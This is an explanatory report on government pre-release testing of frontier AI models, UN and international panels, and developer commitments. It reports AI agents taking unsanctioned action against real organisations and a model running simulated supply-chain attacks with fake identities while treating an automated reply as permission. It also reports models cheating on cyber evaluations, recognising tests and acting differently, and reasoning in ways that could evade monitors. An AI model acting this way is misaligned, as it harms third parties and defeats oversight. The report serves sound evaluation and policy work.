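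Both explanations can be true. In the UN Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: the system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Better security would have removed the third condition and might well have prevented this break-in, but it would not show whether the training had produced the goal.

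The press release is more dramatic than the Panel's summary of the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a phrase that news coverage repeated. In the summary, the Panel calls the incident a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control and gives no probability or date for a severe case. One incident at one company can show that such behaviour is possible outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens or whether existing methods have failed everywhere.

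The UN Panel and the Safety Report treat control differently because their mandates differ. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, so it can treat control mainly as a question of what systems can do and how well safeguards work. The Panel's July report also covers farming and schools, and control is one of its nine points about agents. The report gives less space to the technical problem and more to its unequal consequences. Many countries would be exposed to a failure in a system they had no part in building and cannot inspect. The brief goes further and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security because failures can cross borders.

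The two bodies are not independent sources, however. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and three more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also credited on the 2026 Safety Report. When the Panel repeats a conclusion from that report, it shows that a more diverse group found the conclusion acceptable, but it doesn't add new evidence.

### Citation and influence

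A citation shows that someone found a report useful, or at least respectable. Influence is harder to establish, because it means a decision would have been different without the report. For example, a minister might cite a report to support a policy chosen months earlier.

The UN Panel has made the clearest documented use of the Safety Report, citing the 2026 edition on capabilities, evaluation, open models and governance. Officials also discussed the report at a February session summarised by Digital Watch, which Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Adam Beaumont, the director of UK AISI, attended. Their attendance shows that the report reached people who could act on it, but not that they changed a law or a test because of it.

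The UN Panel has a guaranteed audience because its report is meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's meeting of governments on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. He said that the Panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", and he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate risks. His call is consistent with the Panel's finding that countries have no comparable evaluation standards, but he may have held this view before he read the report. His speech also does not bind any state.

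dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that 22 countries adopted a declaration stating that AI must remain under human control on the same day the Panel published its September brief. Diplomats usually settle the wording of such a declaration in advance, so the brief is unlikely to have shaped it unless the diplomats had seen a draft of the brief. The Panel's July report or Bengio's earlier work may have had some effect, but the timing alone does not prove it.

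At the July launch, an AFP reporter told the co-chairs that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago, and "it didn't work". Many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do, and she asked whether the UN Panel was limited by being unable to do the same. Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue for policy decisions, and that scientists could still campaign outside the Panel. His answer explains who is supposed to act, but not why governments would. So far, the reports have at most given governments a common account of the problem and made it harder for them to claim they didn't know about it.

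### Evidence that others choose to share

Both bodies depend on evidence that others have published or volunteered. The UN Panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the Panel's own members have no better access. For example, its sources on Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, include Anthropic's own technical report. The Panel reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that developers had restricted access to such models.

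It also had figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Because Mozilla repairs its own software, its figures provide some check on Anthropic's claims. They do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or what else the model could do.

The September brief came out about two months after the Hugging Face incident, which is fast for an international body. The Panel could work this quickly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had investigated independently. If the companies had kept quiet, the Panel could not have demanded their records. The Panel acknowledged that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

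Ressa told reporters that many of the gaps in the evidence were about access and standards. She wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access to developers' data in a form that protects users' privacy. Bengio asked for more research outside the leading companies, which have internal versions of their models that nobody else can use.

Guterres responded to the September brief by encouraging experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further with the Panel, dpa-AFX reported. They could explain how a test works or point out a mistake in the Panel's reading of it. But the invitation doesn't oblige their employers to cooperate. A company scientist would still need permission to discuss an unreleased model, and a government tester might have promised the developer confidentiality. The UN Panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue,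 in New York in May 2027. Unless companies or testers agree to share more before then, its members will again have to rely on what others have already disclosed.

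## What does early access let a government test?

Early access lets a government test a model itself before release instead of waiting for others to publish, as the expert panels must. How much it learns depends on how much time and access the developer gives it. Even with ample time and access, some uncertainty remains, because a few failed attempts at a task don't show that the model can't do it, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

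### From notice to publication

A test starts when a developer tells the tester that a new model is coming. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that the institute concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. The computing power used in training is one rough guide to which models those are. The developer knows that figure first, so under a voluntary arrangement the tester depends on the company for notice.

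Before the model arrives, staff choose the tasks, write the scoring rules and draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers review all of it. UK AISI likens this to *preregistration*, the scientific practice of fixing a study's method before collecting data. Preparing this way saves time and makes it harder to change the scoring after an awkward result. Staff leave only the final prompts and settings open, because they have to tune those to the model.

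The two sides also need terms on confidentiality and security. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement among the legal tools. UK AISI gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the work. The tester also asks for *non-logging* guarantees, under which the developer keeps no record of the tester's questions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer that knew the questions could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

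The developer then provides access to the model, normally through a private connection to its servers. UK AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

In the cheapest tests, software asks the model a long list of questions and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Specialists also probe the model by hand. The slowest tests compare people who attempt a task using the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. UK AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use.

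The tester reports privately to the developer before release. The developer may then strengthen a safeguard against a particular attack, or it may do nothing, because it still decides whether to release the model. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, noted that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute would publish selected results but withhold commercial secrets and anything that bears on national security. In the United States, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not even published the rules of the voluntary testing scheme it finalised that August.

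When a tester publishes no warning about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or found something it had to keep private.

### Why days matter

In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests came first and took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they showed a worrying rise in ability, staff spent another week or two on attacks designed for that model and some probing by experts. If those results were also worrying, the third tier was full expert attacks and perhaps studies with human users, which could take several weeks. A model that went through all three tiers could therefore take more than a month to test.

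Developers have often given outside testers little time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was enough time for the institute to run its automated tests, but hardly enough to check and write up the results to its own standard. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any company had given outsiders more time than that.

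However, developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the version testers get four weeks ahead may differ from the one customers get. Extra training or a new search tool can add an ability the testers never saw. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, evaluated a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested preview versions of two later Anthropic models. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that closely resembles the final one, but it said that how close the proxy must be is an open scientific question.

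Testing can also make the released version differ from the tested one. If the developer repairs a safeguard after reading the private report, the results no longer describe the safeguard in use, and only a second test can show whether the repair works. The best compromise is probably a long test of an early version followed by a short test of the final version. Testing after release also helps, although any fault it finds has already reached the public. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* confirms that UK AISI tests models both before and after release.

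### How much of the model the tester can see

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues were the first to set out in full the argument over depth of access. Outside auditors of the leading models then had mostly *black-box* access, meaning they could send the model questions and read its answers. They couldn't try every possible question, so they had to guess which ones mattered and could easily miss a failure that only an unusual input sets off. They also couldn't study the model separately from the filters around it.

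*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives direct evidence about the system. This is compatible with the case for deeper access. A tester with black-box access can learn a good deal by querying a model and studying its answers, but finding no problems that way is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be with deeper access.

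Early access lets a government query a model with its safeguards reduced. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns that the safeguard held once, but not whether the model could have given a correct answer to someone who got past it. The tester can find that out by querying the helpful-only version. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

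Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning (the *chain of thought*) can show whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, misread the task or decided to refuse. Testers do not always get access to this reasoning. In their 2026 case study, Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence for interpreting GPT-5's behaviour.

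*Fine-tuning*, or further training on data that the tester chooses, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. It is especially useful for testing open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it too. With internal documents about the training data, the filters and the company's own findings, testers can aim their tests at likely weak points. A company can also share much less. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

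The deepest access covers the *weights*, which are the model's trained parameters, and the internal activity they produce. Casper and colleagues call this *white-box* access. It lets testers search for weaknesses by calculation instead of guesswork, and look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Under "de facto white-box" access, also their term, testers can run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

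By January 2026 Charnock and colleagues could sort these options into three access levels, each of which adds to the one above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries with and without safeguards; written reasoning; versions from earlier in training | Sensitive topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
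| AL2 | Fine-tuning; the probabilities behind the model's choice of words; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of internal activity; complete control over further training | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

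Charnock and colleagues judge that companies could provide AL2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let UK AISI and CAISI examine several versions of their filters, along with details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues found no public record of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence for those methods comes from open models, so their value on the most advanced closed models is still partly a guess. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as *grey-box* access, an intermediate level, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access, so a company's promise of "grey-box" access leaves unclear whether testers may fine-tune the model.

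More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger in a model can be very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has read all the training data. A tester with only five days does not have time to use a thousand pages of internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

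### Why developers limit access

Theft of the weights is the most serious worry. A thief could run the model without its safeguards and without paying to train it. Outsiders who can see a model's internal activity have a better chance of reconstructing parts of it, and researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from word probabilities alone. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally pass trade secrets from one to another. Testers also learn how to defeat a company's filters, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers.

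Early access also takes engineers' time. They have to set it up, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A longer test may also delay the release.

The testers' own security matters too. In a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it later changed its security arrangements. Developers can fairly cite that incident when they ask for strict conditions. It is a weaker reason to withhold a model's internals, because agents can do this sort of harm with only ordinary tools and a network connection.

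Most of the security problems have known remedies. Testers can work through the developer's servers or in a guarded room on its premises, using accounts that expire. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce of laboratories, evaluators and security experts that the British defence think tank set up to work on the subject. Its report, *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), treats access and security as a single problem to manage. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on tools for evaluating a system while keeping its data confidential, though some of these are still slow on large models.

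Companies have sometimes gone further and denied that deeper access is useful. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. The risk of theft justifies strict conditions on how testers work, but it doesn't show that they would learn nothing. The time testing takes is a harder objection to answer, because four weeks of testing takes up four weeks of the developer's schedule, whatever security tools are used.

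### What a run of failures proves

A model may be able to break into a simulated network even if it fails all ten times a tester asks it to.

Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if the tester could go on for ever. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

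(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing only failures.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. Even 100 failures do not rule out a success rate of just under 3%, and at that rate a criminal who also tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester needs 299 failures in a row to get the upper bound on the success rate below 1%, and no number of failures brings it to zero.

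Repeating a single task is fairly cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from joint work with the security company Irregular, put the average cost of a long run at around $10, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. Repeating many different tasks is expensive, and a tester with a week may not have time to do it. Expert probing by hand is even slower, and UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

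The bound also applies only to the version of the model tested, with the same prompts, tools and limit on computing. If the prompts are poor, all 100 attempts may fail for that reason, and a later user with better prompts may succeed on the first attempt. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that better tools consistently raised results in the institute's cyber tests.

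Computing budgets matter in the same way. Testers measure them in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI explained that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a tester made ten attempts, all of them would fail about 60% of the time with the smaller budget, but only about 3% of the time with the larger one. When all ten fail, the tester would probably see nothing wrong. These figures are illustrative, but in the institute's own tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about 8% of the tasks for the first time. The institute acknowledged that its samples were too small to establish exact success rates.

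UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking.

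A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. One break-in shows that the model can do it under those conditions, as long as the tester checks that it didn't cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* called the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That was already a strong claim in 2024, and later work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes it hard to defend.

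*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from real use. The team, which includes two people who work at UK AISI, gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to classify each one. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

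This experiment measured how well a model recognised tests when asked to look for them. A model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and carry on as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

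Even so, a tester can't assume that the effect is small in the model at hand. Evaluation awareness most undermines reassuring results. A model that refuses every harmful request may be reliably safe, or it may be refusing only because it has recognised a test. More attempts would not expose the deliberate failures that the UN Panel warned about, since those failures would not be independent from one attempt to the next. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may misbehave in a simulation after working out that nothing real is at stake.

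Reading the model's reasoning gives only partial protection because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can instead look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models have rarely given to outsiders.

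More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Testing before release is also harder because the public has not yet used the model, so the tester has no record of its ordinary behaviour to compare with its behaviour in the test.

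One outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

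## What have government tests found, and did they change a release?

Government tests have led developers to repair safeguards, but no developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of a government test. When Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2026, they cited their own assessments or an incident. Little has been published, though, and the public record probably leaves out some cases in which a tester made a difference.

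### The joint tests of 2024 and the repairs of 2025

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share access to them. That year the UK AI Safety Institute published the results of two joint tests, on 19 November for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 18 December for OpenAI's o1. It described both as pre-deployment evaluations, meaning that the testers had the models before customers did. The tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model and publish joint results. Neither company is known to have changed its plans as a result.

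Testing in 2025 had a clearer effect, as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that the two institutes reported in their safeguards. In September 2025, UK AISI described its work with both companies as ongoing and voluntary, so this testing was not tied to a single release date.

Government testers can most easily bring about changes to a model's safeguards. If a tester finds a way past a filter, the developer can reproduce and fix that specific fault, often without delaying the launch. A finding that the model is very good at hacking is harder to act on. The developer usually knows this already, and its main options are to limit who can use the model or delay the release.

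### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which required the model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions of these tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

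The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 7% to 65% (the 95% exact interval). This uncertainty matters little for whether the model can carry out the attack at all, but it matters a great deal when people use such results to rank models or predict how often an attack would work.

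The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

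The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that AISI had early access to the model, but it is less clear whether that access began before the 7 April announcement. Either way, the test came before any general release, because Anthropic had decided not to offer the model to everyone.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no model had finished it before. The April findings were therefore out of date in about a month, although the model's name was the same.

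OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable, because the figure for Mythos Preview was 73% in April, perhaps on a different set of tasks. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before or after its release, and no change to the release has been publicly linked to the test.

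These results were still useful to the British government, because it could compare them with years of earlier tests. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Two models are too few to show whether the trend has changed or this was a one-time jump.

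### GPT-6 Astra before its release

The fullest public record of a pre-release test concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether the model would attack targets nobody had told it to attack. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. AI systems had recently done this to real targets during cyber tests, and UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in one of its own exercises.

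The testers gave Astra a hard cybersecurity challenge, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though someone had left the internet connected by accident. In fact, other language models wrote every tool response, so Astra could not reach a real system. The testers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block hacking.

Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project that had nothing to do with the challenge. It created fake identities, made harmless contributions to win the developers' trust, and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

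OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, puts the frequency at 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 of 500 when the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which covers UK AISI's 28 September post, gives a rate of 29.2% for completed attacks, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. It is unclear why the 12% and 29.2% figures differ. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from different runs or a different way of counting.

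The main uncertainty is whether Astra believed the test was real. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation, so the test may make it look less safe than it is. However, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that believes it is in a simulation may still attack real systems.

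OpenAI describes Astra as its most aligned model. In the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into nearby infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. UK AISI found the opposite ranking, but both results can be right because the tests measured somewhat different things. OpenAI mainly claimed that Astra respects *explicit* restrictions, and the drop from 60 attacks to 2 supports that. UK AISI's test showed what Astra may do when a restriction is only implied, which matters because people rarely list everything an agent must not do.

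UK AISI also measured how easily someone could supervise Astra by reading its written reasoning. It estimated that Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with 3.6 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. When told to control the form or content of its reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but the institute did not test whether Astra actually does so. It also could not complete its planned tests of Astra as an agent.

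OpenAI attributed the limited depth of this analysis to a "limited amount of testing time" but still released the model. It published the institute's findings in the system card, which is some evidence of openness, but did not cite them there as the reason for any change to the launch. The company did add a system, based on one it already used internally, that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task.

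### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a harder simulated network in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network represents a company. Specialists had reviewed its security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but they are still much firmer evidence of reliability than April's three successes in ten attempts. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

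Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. A misconfiguration may explain part of the surprise. It gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, although the models had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside the network, but not whether they could have got in from outside.

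In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

These results for GPT-6 Astra came out almost three months after its public release. It is unclear whether the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. No public change to either release followed, but the NCSC used the findings to tell organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take old systems offline if they could not maintain them. A test can therefore protect people even when the developer does nothing, provided the tester publishes in time.

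### What changed in each case

| Case | Did the government test before release? | What changed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | No visible effect | None |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Ongoing work, not tied to one release | Safeguards repaired | Government tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, before any general release | Access restricted | Anthropic's own assessment |
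| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Unclear | No visible effect | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Release delayed and cyber access restricted | OpenAI's own tests and the Hugging Face incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No government test publicly known | Release shelved | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Results published after release for GPT-6 Astra; unclear for GPT-6.2 Astra | No visible effect on release | None |

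A company's public account of a release decision includes only the reasons it chose to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI may have discussed results with testers privately, and a company that expects a government test may prepare more carefully for it. The institute's findings on Mythos Preview are consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was too powerful for general release, but this does not show that they influenced the decision.

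The timing is more informative for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of cyber ability. In the same announcement, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and promised to work with government agencies on testing. So the company had begun to hold Astra back before it carried out that promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It cited OpenAI's own evaluations and lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

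A private government result could still have lengthened the delay or shaped the restrictions, but the published explanation does not depend on any government testing.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

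UK AISI published its post on GPT-6 Astra the same day. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* suggested that OpenAI had suspended the newer model because its protections might not be enough to stop supply chain attacks, but gave no evidence that the institute's test had caused the decision. OpenAI had known the test results since at least 3 September, when it published them, so they could have prompted it to look more closely at the next model. They could equally have played no part, since OpenAI was already running its own tests of whether models stay within scope.

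OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI found that the model attacked targets outside its scope, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a similar fault itself. This may mean that OpenAI gives more weight to its own tests than to a government's, but the two cases are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra nearly always obeyed an explicit limit, its filters were off during the institute's test, and OpenAI's own results for it were good. Without the detailed results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether its fault was more serious.

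The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a test result, even when no law requires it. It also shows how much depends on the company, since the same people ran the tests, judged the results and decided what to do.

### Results that stay private

The published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and many of them remain unpublished. Readers cannot tell from that total how many tests came before release, how many found a serious problem, or how many developers responded.

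Governments have a good security reason to withhold some test findings. A description of how a tester got past a biological safeguard also shows others how to do it. Developers may also share less if they expect a government to publish their secrets, and under a voluntary scheme the government cannot easily replace access that a company withdraws.

But secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the system works. Outsiders would not know if a government tester had persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model, or if a company had ignored a serious warning. A count of visible effects therefore understates the influence of testing and leaves out its failures. Legislators have to decide without this information whether to fund these institutes or give them stronger powers.

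Much of this information could be public without helping an attacker. A tester could publish the model's name, the dates of access, whether the tester had access to versions without safeguards, whether it reported a serious problem, and whether the developer acted before release. It could leave out the prompts and technical details, and wait to publish until the developer had fixed any faults. OpenAI did something similar in Astra's system card. It reported that the model had broken into a hardened browser and an operating system, but didn't name the products or describe the methods.

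The Astra case also shows why the tester should publish its own account. For 25 days, OpenAI's system card was the main public source for what UK AISI had found. Outsiders learned only from the institute's later post that its figure for completed attacks was more than twice the rate in the card, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved better on the same test.

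## What have developers promised, and have they kept it?

The main AI developers have signed three sets of public promises on safety since 2023: one under President Biden, one at the Seoul summit and one under President Trump. Each is a *voluntary commitment*, meaning that no law required the developers to make it. None guarantees a government access to a model before release. Companies have done fairly well at publishing safety policies and working with outside testers, but worse at keeping promises that might have delayed a model's release.

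### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, less than six weeks after Sunak announced that three companies would give Britain early access, the Biden administration secured promises from seven. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names eight that joined later: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer ever joined.

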